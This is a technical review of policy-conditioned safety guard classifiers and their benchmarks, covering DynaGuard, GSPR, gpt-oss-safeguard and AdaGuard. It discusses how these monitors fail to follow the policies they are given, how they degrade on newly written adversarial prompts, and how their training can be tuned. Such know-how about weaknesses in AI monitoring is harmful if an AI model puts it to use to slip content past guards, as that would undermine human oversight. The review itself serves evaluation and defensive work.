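The six safety benchmarks don't all share a taxonomy. WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, had an F1 of 83.0% on Aegis 2.0 and 83.5% on BeaverTails, although each has its own list of harms. Guards evidently transfer between conventional harm taxonomies with moderate losses, at least when they only have to choose between safe and unsafe. On DynaBench, however, WildGuard's F1 was about 59 points below its average on the safety benchmarks.

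On DynaBench, the standard deviation of WildGuard's F1 is almost as large as its mean, so its scores must have varied widely from run to run. With six runs, the standard error of its mean is about 7.6 points, so differences of two or three points are too small to rank WildGuard, NemoGuard and GuardReasoner. The drop in scores from the safety benchmarks to DynaBench is far too large to be noise. GuardReasoner's scores hardly varied between runs, so it fails consistently.

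### Is DynaBench a fair test?

Many of DynaBench's rules have nothing to do with harm. Hoover and colleagues sorted the 5,000 rules behind the training set into groups such as transactions, user experience and task routing, with examples including "Do not give discounts". The test set uses different rules, but their writers also based them on effects on a business. Failing to enforce a discount policy is weak evidence that a safety guard is defective.

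Hoover and colleagues defend DynaBench's choice of rules by citing Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. The case is a good reason for companies to want a guard that can enforce such rules, but it doesn't make DynaBench a good measure of how well a safety guard handles another company's definition of hate speech.

Hoover and colleagues gave LlamaGuard3 the policy in a way that makes its score even harder to interpret. They kept its 14 standard categories and put the entire policy in a fifteenth, "Policy Violations". The guard had to check up to 91 unrelated rules within one category, which probably looked very different from its training examples. The standard categories also still applied, so the guard could correctly apply one of them to flag content that the new policy allowed. The 13.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how LlamaGuard3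 would perform with a well-written harm taxonomy in its usual format.

But the catch-all category can't explain all the low scores. WildGuard and GuardReasoner were prompted to judge directly whether the assistant had violated the policy, and both still had an F1 of about 21 or 22%. ShieldGemma, Google's guard, had a prompt with a separate place for the policy and did better, at 38.2%. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, scored 70.1% on the same dialogues, so a model that can follow written rules can handle much of the test.

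When GuardReasoner wrote out its reasoning, its average on the safety benchmarks rose from 75.1% to 81.5%, but its F1 on DynaBench fell from 51.1% to 22.0%. DynaBench's rules and dialogues were the same in both cases, so the presence of business rules can't explain the 29-point drop. One plausible explanation is that GuardReasoner learned to reason about conventional harm and kept doing so even when the policy covered something else.

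Hoover and colleagues also break down the errors of DynaGuard-8B, the guard they trained for this task, by failure mode. It was wrong on 73.4% of the cases that required factual knowledge, 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules and 53.4% of those that involved counting. These cases would be difficult under any taxonomy, so part of DynaBench's difficulty is unrelated to changes in the definition of harm. DynaGuard-8B was wrong on only 1.4% of the cases with industry-specific policies, so unfamiliar business subjects evidently cause little trouble for a guard that has learned to apply written rules. The table doesn't cover other guards, whose results on the "ultra safety" and "anti safety" cases would have been the best evidence of how guards handle a change in the boundary between safe and unsafe.

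In a smaller experiment, Hoover and colleagues controlled for most differences between guards by training one general language model, Qwen3-4B, only on examples from four conventional safety datasets. Its F1 on WildGuard's test set rose from 41.0% to 79.6%, but its F1 on DynaBench, which tests the ability to apply other rules, rose only from 26.7% to 33.3%. The same amount of training on DynaBench's own examples raised its DynaBench F1 to 75.4%, so the model was large enough to do the task.

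### A test with more familiar harms

The complaint about business rules applies less to Roblox's benchmark, RobloxGuard-Eval. Its taxonomy includes platform rules, such as a ban on directing users to other sites, but most of the violations fall under more familiar categories. The benchmark contains 2,872 prompt-response pairs from people who tried to provoke a language model into violations. Three policy experts labelled each pair, and at least two had to agree on the label.

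| Guard | F1 on BeaverTails (%) | F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 69.7 | 3.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 15.1 |
| NemoGuard | 77.6 | 23.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8 | 55.5 |
| Roblox Guard | 87.3 | 79.6 |
| Roblox Guard without synthetic data | 85.3 | 20.3 |

Of the 2,872 pairs, 892 contain a violation. A guard that labelled every pair unsafe would catch all 892 and have an F1 of 47%. LlamaGuard3, WildGuard and NemoGuard had much lower F1 scores. LlamaGuard3's F1 of 3.5% would mean it caught about 16 of the 892 violations, assuming it raised no false alarms.

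Missing categories can't explain scores this low. Judging by their names, nine of Roblox's categories have counterparts in ordinary harm taxonomies: child exploitation, terrorism, bullying, self-harm, hate speech, violence, sexual content, illegal goods and personal information. These nine categories account for 551 of the 892 violations. A guard that caught all 551, missed everything else and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of 76%.

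Some of the remaining gap probably comes from categories that have familiar names but wider definitions. Roblox groups romance with sexual content, and Nandwana and colleagues point out that dating talk may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for minors. Prompt wording may also have contributed. Nandwana and colleagues say they supplied the taxonomy with each item, but they don't give the exact prompt for each rival guard.

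The novelty of the attacks could also matter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public datasets to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. He changed the prompts but did not give the guard a new policy, so this is a failure on new content. RobloxGuard-Eval changes both the content and the policy.

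Roblox Guard did far better than the other guards, but the company was testing its own model on its own taxonomy. Nandwana and colleagues say the model needed no task-specific tuning, although its training data included about 174,000 synthetic examples. To make these, they gave a language model a policy document covering all the safety categories and had it write prompts designed to provoke violations. When they retrained the guard on public datasets alone, its F1 fell from 79.6% to 20.3% on RobloxGuard-Eval, but by only 2 points on BeaverTails.

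The synthetic examples made up 45% of the training data, so the guard retrained without them was also trained on much less text. This may have hurt its performance, because its F1 on OpenAI's moderation set fell from 70.3% to 49.2%, even though Roblox hadn't written the synthetic data for that taxonomy. Its score on BeaverTails barely changed, which suggests that having less training text wasn't the main problem for familiar harms. The guard seems to have needed examples based on Roblox's policy to apply Roblox's definitions.

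## Guards that read the policy when they classify

Roblox Guard could apply Roblox's definitions only after training on examples built from Roblox's own policy. A policy-conditioned guard is meant to spare the operator that work. The operator includes the written policy in the guard's input along with the content, and edits the policy when the definition of harm changes. The guard still needs training, but the aim is to teach it to apply any written rules, including rules that were not in its training data.

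### From policy to verdict

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in 20b and 120b versions (about 20 and 120 billion parameters), is one such guard. The operator puts the policy in the system message, the part of the input reserved for instructions, and the content to classify in the user message. Suppose the homework helper's policy has a rule M1 against medical dosing advice, an exception M2 for telling a child to ask a pharmacist, and further rules on bullying and weapons. The content is the assistant's reply about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol.

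The guard first writes out its reasoning. Ideally, it uses the policy's definitions to determine what "dosing advice" covers, sets aside the rules on bullying and weapons, and compares the reply with M1 and M2. The reply gives an amount and a period, so M1 applies, and it doesn't mention a pharmacist, so M2 does not. The guard then gives its verdict in the format the operator requested. OpenAI's guide suggests a violation flag, the identifier of the broken rule and a one- or two-sentence rationale. The guard should classify the same reply as permitted when the system message contains the pharmacy's policy.

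One language model writes the reasoning and the verdict word by word. No separate component looks up the rules, and nothing in the design forces the model to consult every relevant rule. The rule it cites helps a human reviewer check the decision, but the citation can be wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the written reasoning may include invented content that does not reflect the policy supplied.

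Long policies are harder to apply because content violates a policy if it breaks any one rule. If a guard judged each rule correctly 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would judge every rule correctly 82% of the time for a ten-rule policy and 36% of the time for a fifty-rule policy. On DynaBench, the set of business policies and dialogues described earlier, Hoover and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a general language model, dropped below 50% on policies with more than 31 rules. DynaGuard-8B, which they trained from it, stayed above 50% on the longest policy, which had 91 rules.

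OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard gives reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early tests. It also found that supplying several policies at once reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. An operator with a long rulebook may therefore have to shorten it, at the risk of cutting important exceptions.

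### DynaGuard: thousands of invented policies

A guard can learn to ignore a policy text that never changes. Hoover and colleagues varied the policy between examples. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used three language models to expand them to 5,000, and removed the ambiguous ones. They then combined rules by theme and had a language model paraphrase them, producing 40,000 different policies with a median of four rules each.

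For each policy, a language model wrote a dialogue between an invented customer and a company's agent. The instructions covered four situations, pairing either an ordinary customer or one trying to trick the agent with an agent that either follows the rules or breaks them. If every violation had involved a manipulative customer, a guard could have learned to detect manipulation and ignore the policy. However, each dialogue was written for its own policy, so the procedure does not deliberately show the guard the same dialogue passing under one policy and failing under another.

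The labels are reasonably good. Three annotators checked 743 of the harder training examples and agreed with the existing label on 92.6%.

Hoover and colleagues mixed 40,000 of these examples with 40,000 from four conventional safety datasets. They converted the safety labels into short policies, such as a ban on content that promotes hate speech, and wrote 60 such policies for the WildGuard data alone. They first trained the model with supervised learning, using the cross-entropy loss described earlier. They then trained it on 11,000 examples with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same input, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This average replaces the critic used in proximal policy optimization, so GRPO doesn't require training a second network.

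The resulting DynaGuard-8B had an F1 of 73.1% on DynaBench and averaged 81.1% on six safety benchmarks, compared with 60.7% and 68.8% for Qwen3-8B before training. To find out which data produced the gains, Hoover and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on different mixtures. Each trained version in the table had a reinforcement stage with 11,000 examples, drawn from the same source or mixture as its supervised data.

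| Training data | Supervised examples | F1 on WildGuard (%) | F1 on DynaBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety datasets only | 40,000 | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench only | 40,000 | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 40,000 | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each | 80,000 | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Safety data did little to raise the DynaBench score, but DynaBench data, which contains no safety taxonomy, raised the WildGuard score by 27 points. Practice in applying arbitrary rules evidently helps a model detect ordinary harm. However, the model trained only on DynaBench scored 11.6 points lower on WildGuard than the safety-trained one. A short policy leaves out some of the information a guard needs to detect harm, and the guard has to learn it from safety examples.

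The two abilities also trade off against each other. The 80,000-example mixture contains as many supervised examples from each source as the single-source runs, but the model trained on it scored 5.1 points lower on WildGuard than the one trained on safety data alone and 3.6 points lower on DynaBench than the one trained on DynaBench data alone. When reinforcement learning continued beyond 11,000 examples, results on the DynaBench part of the validation set kept improving while results on the safety part got worse. The larger mixture has the best average of the two scores at 73.2%, slightly ahead of the smaller mixture at 72.0% and DynaBench data alone at 71.7%. An operator who mostly needs to catch conventional harms would do better with more safety data.

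The same team designed DynaBench's training and test sets. Hoover and colleagues ran a more independent check with IFEval, a benchmark of writing instructions such as a required format for lists. They used each instruction word for word as a policy and asked DynaGuard-8B to judge answers from another language model, Ministral-8B. DynaGuard caught 157 of the 232 answers that broke their instructions and wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 that followed them. When Ministral-8B received DynaGuard's explanations and tried again, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from LlamaGuard3, NemoGuard and GuardReasoner produced no improvement. These instructions have nothing to do with safety, but the test shows that DynaGuard can apply rules its developers didn't write.

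### GSPR: many taxonomies and a changing list

Li and colleagues trained their guard, GSPR, on more conventional harms. They used 19 taxonomies with 167 "policies", their term for individual categories with definitions. More than half of these came from the human-resources rules of technology companies and from education, and the rest from familiar safety datasets. The guard receives the content and a list of categories, and must write its reasoning, a verdict and the single most relevant category.

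For each training example, Li and colleagues include only a sample of the taxonomy's categories, sometimes adding one called "others", so that the guard doesn't memorize a fixed list. The sample always includes the correct category, so an unsafe example is never relabeled "safe". Llama Guard's training, by contrast, sometimes removed the violated category and changed the label to "safe". Li and colleagues' procedure therefore trains GSPR to choose from unfamiliar lists, but not to allow harmful-looking content that the operator's policy doesn't prohibit.

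Training began with a small supervised stage to teach the format. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's language model, received the correct labels for a sample of items and wrote an explanation that went through the policies one at a time. After filtering, 1,383 explanations remained. Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, with the reward

R = F × (0.55 V + 0.45 C)

where V is 1 for a correct verdict and C is 1 for a correct category, and both are otherwise 0. F is 1 for a properly formatted answer, 0.5 if the answer continues at length after the reasoning, and 0 if the format is wrong. Suppose the guard writes five well-formatted answers about the same item: two are entirely correct, two have the right verdict and the wrong category, and one has both wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.55, 0.55 and 0, with a mean of 0.62. Training makes the first two answers more likely, the next two slightly less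 likely and the last much less likely. A correct verdict for the wrong reason therefore earns something, but not enough to be encouraged when better answers are available.

Li and colleagues tested GSPR on four datasets whose taxonomies were not in its training data. Safety accuracy is the share of items given the right verdict, and category accuracy is the share given the right category, which is "not applicable" for safe items.

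| Guard | Safety accuracy (%) | Category accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no guard training | 86.89 | 54.46 |
| GSPR trained from Qwen2.5-7B | 92.84 | 79.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, no guard training | 92.70 | 76.48 |
| GSPR trained from Qwen3-8B | 93.11 | 79.85 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 91.27 | 77.40 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 88.95 | 71.21 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 91.77 | 5.96 |

GSPR has the best overall scores, but Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no guard training, came within half a point on safety and 3.4 points on categories. Most of the category gap comes from HEx-PHI, where GSPR named the right category for about 33 more of the 290 prompts. On OpenAI's moderation set, GSPR did worse than Qwen3-8B on both measures. Guard training helped the older Qwen2.5 a lot but only slightly helped Qwen3, which could already pick a category from a list.

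The safety accuracies are also less impressive than they look because the labels are imbalanced. Every prompt in HEx-PHI is unsafe, and 91% of the items in Do-Not-Answer are safe. Always choosing each dataset's more common label would give an average accuracy of 81%. On Do-Not-Answer, this baseline would score 91.0%, compared with 92.3% for GSPR, whose F1 was only 47.1%. The four taxonomies mostly cover familiar harms such as hate, violence and self-harm, so the datasets test whether a guard can handle new lists and definitions more than whether it can reverse a verdict when the policy changes.

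LlamaGuard3 scored 5.96% mainly because of its output format. Li and colleagues found that it could answer only in a fixed format and could not report the categories they had supplied.

GSPR's most informative ablation concerns RSafe, another reasoning guard trained by reinforcement learning. RSafe was retrained from Qwen3-8B on GSPR's data, with its usual fixed list of policies in the prompt and a reward for the verdict alone. Its category accuracy on the four unseen datasets was 18.45%, compared with 76.48% for the untrained model. With the same procedure and reward but GSPR's prompt, which varies the list and asks for a category, accuracy was 72.16%. Training on a fixed list therefore seems to have destroyed most of the model's existing ability to identify categories, while varying the list largely preserved it. Adding the supervised stage and a reward for correct categories raised accuracy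 to 79.85%.

The evidence for GRPO itself is weaker. On Qwen2.5, Li and colleagues report category accuracy of 62.17% for supervised training alone, 76.43% for proximal policy optimization and 79.70% for GRPO. The first two runs skipped the preliminary stage with Gemini's explanations, but the GRPO figures are identical to those from the run that included it. Without that stage, GRPO reached only 56.11%.

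Two students examined 80 of GSPR's wrong answers on OpenAI's moderation set. In 20, the guard misread the policy or applied it too broadly, and in 17 it flagged content that the policy allowed. In another 10, its final answer contradicted its reasoning.

### gpt-oss-safeguard: rewards for matching expert judgments

OpenAI first developed its approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that model by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, with a reward that depended on whether the model's judgment matched a human expert's, not on how it reasoned from the policy. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are public implementations of this approach, trained from OpenAI's general gpt-oss models. OpenAI has not published the training policies or how many there were, so outsiders can't tell how much a given policy differs from those in the training data.

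In OpenAI's main internal test, the guard receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the guard labels it correctly under every policy.

| Model | Correct under all supplied policies (%) |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1 |

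The guard training added 13.8 points to the larger model and 11.5 to the smaller one. Size made much less difference, as the two guards scored only 2.7 points apart. OpenAI was surprised that the guards did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model.

The 46.3% score is from a strict test, which counts an item as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per item. If there were five, with independent errors, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy, and the base model's 32.5% to about 80%. With ten policies, the figures would be about 93% and 89%. These are only rough guides because errors are probably correlated. An operator who uses a single policy should expect much better than 46%, but the 46% figure is relevant to one who needs every label to be right, for example to route content to different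 review teams.

The gains were smaller on public data. The 120b guard had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and 79.3% on ToxicChat, compared with 80.4% and 76.7% for its base model. For the moderation set, OpenAI used its own internal policies, with one adapted to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, it used a short prompt based on some of those policies. Neither result therefore tests the guard on another organization's rules. Li and colleagues' four datasets come closer to such a test, and on them the 20b guard scored below the untrained Qwen3-8B on both measures. However, Li and colleagues used their own prompt template, and a list of categories may understate this guard's performance, since OpenAI's guide recommends explicit criteria and examples near the boundary.

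OpenAI, which developed gpt-oss-safeguard, states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can outperform it when it reasons from a policy alone. It adds that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. This is probably because labels settle cases that the policy leaves open. For example, a classifier would learn from a thousand labelled answers about medicines whether an operator treats a dose in grams as generic information, while a guard with only the policy would have to guess.

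Labels take time to collect, however, and OpenAI says it can update a policy for Safety Reasoner faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model with a stricter policy, then relaxes the policy as it learns more about the risks. A written policy is therefore most useful in the first weeks of a new rule, or when a rule applies too rarely or too briefly to justify a labelling project.

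### When written reasoning helps

DynaGuard, GSPR and gpt-oss-safeguard can all reason before they answer, but they differ in too many other ways for comparing them to show whether reasoning helps. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA ran a controlled comparison by training the same general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on WildGuard's training data in several ways. One version learned to give only the verdict, while another learned to write reasoning first, using explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that had received the dataset's taxonomy and the correct label.

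They then tested each version on ordinary safety benchmarks and on two sets with custom policies. DynaGuardrail, which is a different benchmark from DynaBench, combines general safety and prompt injection with bans on financial and tax advice. CoSApien has policies that can contradict ordinary safety rules, such as one that permits slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in film work. The table gives F1 in per cent.

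| Version | Safety benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSApien | Average on custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard training | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 | 78.8 |
| Verdict only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| Trained in both modes, verdict only | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Trained in both modes, full reasoning | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.8 |

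Reasoning made almost no difference on the safety benchmarks or on DynaGuardrail, whose policies overlap with the training taxonomy. Nearly all the gain came from CoSApien, where ordinary training left the guard no better than the untrained model, while training with reasoning raised its F1 by about 6 points. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gain, because the full-reasoning version's CoSApien scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points across four runs. But those runs sampled new answers from one trained model, so they don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

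Length also mattered on CoSApien. A single sentence of about 15 tokens lost most of the advantage there, though it did as well as the full 300 tokens on the safety benchmarks. One sentence is probably enough to name a familiar harm but too short to compare content with a rule that allows something unusual.

When Hoover and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 40,000 DynaBench examples with labels alone, its F1 was 75.9% on DynaBench and 53.2% on WildGuard. With reasoning and the reinforcement stage, the figures were 75.4% and 68.0%. The gain was on ordinary safety rather than custom policies, the reverse of Sreedhar and colleagues' result, but in both studies reasoning helped most on the test less like the training data. That test was WildGuard for Hoover and colleagues, who trained on business rules, and CoSApien for Sreedhar and colleagues, who trained on WildGuard's data. This pattern is suggestive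 at best, because Hoover and colleagues' reasoning version also had 11,000 examples of reinforcement learning that the labels-only version lacked.

GuardReasoner is the exception, since it did much worse on DynaBench when it wrote out its reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, its training included no safety policies, which fits the earlier suggestion that it had learned to reason about conventional harm. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 was given a taxonomy when it wrote the explanations for Sreedhar and colleagues' guard.

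Sreedhar and colleagues also found that a guard needs fewer training examples when they include reasoning. A guard trained on only 500 examples with reasoning, repeated 50 times, averaged 86.4% on custom policies, compared with 84.5% for the verdict-only guard trained on the full dataset. They then combined WildGuard's examples with dialogues in which the system instructions list the topics an assistant may and may not discuss, and the guard must decide whether a turn stays within the allowed topics. This raised F1 on CoSApien to 90.9%, from 88.2% for the best version without the dialogues. As with DynaGuard, training on rules that change from one example to the next improved performance on unseen policies, even though most of those rules had little to do with harm.

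### Speed and cost

This flexibility requires more computation for every item because the guard must process the policy along with the content. With a 500-token policy, checking a 50-token message means processing 550 tokens. An operator can reduce this computation by placing the policy first and storing the intermediate results for reuse. The computation for written reasoning is harder to reduce because the reasoning differs for each item and the model produces it one token at a time.

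| Guard | Policies in training | What it writes | Reported speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 40,000 built from 5,000 rules, plus safety datasets | Verdict alone, or reasoning first | Verdict alone loses 0.6 points of F1 on DynaBench and 1.5 on safety benchmarks |
| GSPR (from Qwen3-8B) | 19 taxonomies, 167 categories | Short reasoning, verdict, category | 78 words per item, against 371 for untrained Qwen3-8B |
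| gpt-oss-safeguard | Not published | Reasoning at low, medium or high effort, then the operator's format | Too slow and costly to run on all of a platform's content, according to OpenAI |
| Guard trained on WildGuard data by Sreedhar and colleagues | One safety taxonomy | Verdict alone, one sentence, or full reasoning | 0.019, 0.026 or 0.051 seconds per item |

The times in the last row are averages for batches on eight A100 graphics processors, so a single request would take longer. Full reasoning takes 171% longer than a verdict alone, and one sentence of reasoning takes 35% longer. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest training a guard in both modes, then using the fast mode while the taxonomy stays the same and the reasoning mode for new or changed policies. Their results support this, since the combined guard's fast mode matched its reasoning mode on safety benchmarks and was 3.3 points behind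 on CoSApien.

GSPR shows that training can shorten the reasoning without an obvious loss in performance. The version trained from Qwen2.5 averaged 34 words per item. A version trained from Qwen3 with a reward for the verdict alone wrote 1,374 words and mixed languages in nearly a third of its answers, so the short output depends on the details of training. GSPR's unseen datasets contain no policies as contrary as CoSApien's, and short reasoning might hurt performance more on policies like those.

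In some of its launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. To reduce this, it uses small, fast classifiers to select content in sensitive domains, such as biology or self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. In some cases it also runs the check in the background so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes afterwards if the content is unsafe.

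The first stage of such a system can bring back the problem that policy-conditioned guards are supposed to solve. The guard receives only what the small classifier forwards, and that classifier's definition of what to forward is fixed in its weights. If it forwards 60% of the content that a new rule prohibits, and the guard catches 90% of what it receives, the system catches only 54%. Selecting by broad domain, as OpenAI does, is safer than selecting by likely violation, because a domain usually changes less than the rules within it. But the homework helper's ban on dosing advice would still fail if the first stage forwarded only content about self-harm and weapons. The operator would have to add medicines to the list of domains, and perhaps train another classifier, before the guard could apply the new rule.

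## Do policy-conditioned guards follow the policy they are given?

A policy-conditioned guard receives the operator's rules, but its design does not guarantee that its verdict depends on them. Content that looks harmful usually also violates the policy, so a guard can be highly accurate while mostly judging how harmful the content looks.

Suppose the homework helper's operator tests a guard on 1,000 replies. For 900 of them, the policy gives the same verdict as an ordinary sense of harm. Instructions for making a weapon are unsafe, for example, and a paragraph on photosynthesis is safe. The other 100 are dosing answers, which look harmless but violate this policy. A guard that ignores the policy can still reach 90% accuracy by getting the first 900 right, the same score as a guard that applies the policy but makes a mistake on one reply in ten. If the operator later permits dosing answers,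 only the second guard will change its verdicts.

### The counterfactual policy test

A counterfactual policy test can distinguish these two guards. The tester keeps the content fixed, changes the policy so that the right verdict changes, and checks whether the guard's verdict changes to match. In the paracetamol example, the tester submits the reply about the 4-gram limit twice, once with the pharmacy's policy and once with the homework helper's.

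| Verdict under the pharmacy's policy | Verdict under the homework helper's policy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | The guard follows both policies |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The guard flags dosing answers whatever the policy |
| Safe | Safe | The guard permits dosing answers whatever the policy |
| Unsafe | Safe | The guard gets both policies wrong |

The tester should score verdicts in pairs, with the same content judged under two policies that require opposite verdicts. A pair counts as right only if both verdicts are right. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so its accuracy is 50% but it gets no pairs right. A guard that guesses at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right, so a pair score near zero suggests that the guard is giving the same verdict under both policies.

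Two whole policies differ in length and wording as well as in the relevant rule, so a stricter test edits a single rule. The tester could delete M1, the homework helper's rule against dosing advice, and keep the rules on bullying and weapons. The guard's verdict on dosing advice should then change from unsafe to safe. Adding M1 to a policy that lacks it should change the verdict from safe to unsafe. A good test includes both edits, because a guard that calls everything safe would give the correct verdict after every deletion.

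Other edits to the policy don't change what it prohibits, so they shouldn't change the verdict. For example, rule M1 means the same thing if it is moved from the top of the list to the bottom or renamed R7. If either edit changes the verdict, the guard is relying on something other than what the rule prohibits.

### Deleting and reordering rules

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran deletion and reordering tests on three existing models. When they removed the entire policy, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, and F1 dropped below 6% because the models called almost everything safe. The models evidently needed some rules in the input to report violations.

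They then deleted only the rules each unsafe item violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". In a separate test, they reordered the rules, which should have had no effect. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Verdict flips to safe after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Items with the same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 75.60 | 72.83 | 79.64 |
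| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82 | 77.25 | 77.68 | 89.13 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36 | 81.65 | 74.23 | 86.73 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | Not reported | 60.70 | 67.07 | 65.66 |

DynaGuard-8B had the highest accuracy in the original order and the lowest flip rate. If it behaved the same way on dosing answers, it would still flag nearly two thirds of them after the operator deleted M1. This would be a serious problem for a company that launches a product with a strict policy and relaxes it later, as OpenAI often does.

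The reordering test used 2,000 examples from GuardSet-X, where a single rule determines each label. With that many examples, each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so DynaGuard-8B's 7.4-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The deletion test is harder to assess because Li, Zhao and Xiao don't report its dataset or sample size. The models' F1 scores with the full policy match those the paper reports for a modified version of DynaBench, so the dialogues probably came from that dataset. It is also unclear whether the flip rate covers every unsafe item or only those the model had flagged before the deletion.

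That ambiguity matters because Qwen3-4B flags very little. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original DynaBench contains 267 violations. Qwen3-4B's accuracy and F1 on that set imply that it detected only 35 of them and called the other 232 safe. If the flip rate covered all unsafe items, Qwen3-4B should score around 87% or more, not 64%. The rate therefore probably covers only items the model had flagged.

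In that case, Qwen3-4B's 64% may be based on only about 35 dialogues, with a standard error of about 8 points. DynaGuard-8B's 36% would be based on many more, since it detected 184 of the 267 violations when Feng and colleagues tested it. The 28-point gap is too large to be sampling error alone, but the two models would have been tested on different dialogues. Qwen3-4B may have flagged only the clearest violations, where it is easiest to see that the verdict depends on one rule.

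### Did specialised training make DynaGuard worse?

Li, Zhao and Xiao infer that fine-tuning on policies "eroded" the ability to reason about them, which general models retain. To show this, they would need to test the same model before and after fine-tuning. They instead compared DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3-4B.

Other results in the same paper also fit poorly with erosion. DynaGuard-8B gave the same verdict in every rule order more often than Qwen3-4B did, and it was still slightly more accurate after reordering. It was also more accurate (71.82% vs. 63.05%) on the modified DynaBench, which reorders the rules in half of the examples and, in 30% of the originally unsafe examples, deletes every violated rule and changes the label to safe.

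The share of verdicts that stay the same when the rules are reordered is a better measure of whether order matters than the change in accuracy, because changes in opposite directions can leave accuracy the same. Qwen3-4B's changes largely cancelled out, while more of DynaGuard-8B's went from right to wrong than the reverse, so DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell more. GuardReasoner-3B became 6.4 points more accurate after reordering, which isn't evidence that it follows policies well. Li, Zhao and Xiao also cite the large standard deviations of the share of unchanged verdicts, between 31 and 47 points, as evidence of arbitrary verdicts, but these add no information because the mean of a yes-or-no measure determines its standard deviation. A mean of 86.73%, for example, gives a standard deviation of about 34 points.

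DynaGuard may never have learned to stop flagging content when a rule is removed, because its developers wrote each training dialogue for a single policy. The labels could also explain part of the low flip rate. A dialogue written to violate one rule may violate a second that nobody labelled, and a guard that detected the second violation would be marked wrong.

The results for the smaller DynaGuard-4B are better evidence of a real weakness, because Li, Zhao and Xiao tested it on both versions of DynaBench. Its accuracy fell from 71.82% on the original to 59.48% on the modified version, while LPG's fell only from 73.90% to 72.19%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.90% to 63.05%, probably because it rarely flags anything and the modified version contains more safe items.

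That left LPG just 0.37 points ahead of DynaGuard-8B on the modified version, or about two of the 543 dialogues. LPG had the advantage of training on freshly sampled and shuffled rule lists, but its unsafe training examples always included the violated rule, so it was not trained on the deletions either. The published flip rates do not include LPG, so they can't show whether its training solved the problem.

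### Two guards on each other's benchmarks

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues released a guard, AdaGuard, and a benchmark, AdaptiveSafety, which has 1,000 test items and policies of up to 100 rules. Most items are logs of an AI agent using tools, and 117 are standalone user requests. Variants change either a permission, threshold or exception in the policy or what the agent did, and keep the other the same. The distinctions can be small. For example, an agent that tries to delete a file but gets an error has violated a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them.

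Feng and colleagues tested their guard and several others on AdaptiveSafety and DynaBench. The last three models in the table come from neither AdaGuard's nor DynaGuard's developers. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for each rule.

| Model | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety (%) | Accuracy on DynaBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.10 | 80.11 |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.30 | 71.82 |
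| AdaGuard-8B | 89.50 | 76.80 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 58.90 | 51.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.10 | 83.06 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72.10 | 80.85 |
| Jev | 82.40 | 83.61 |

DynaGuard-8B beats AdaGuard-4B by 8 points on DynaBench but trails it by 25 points on AdaptiveSafety. Each guard does better on the benchmark its own developers wrote, so an operator who looked at only one benchmark could choose a different guard depending on which one it was.

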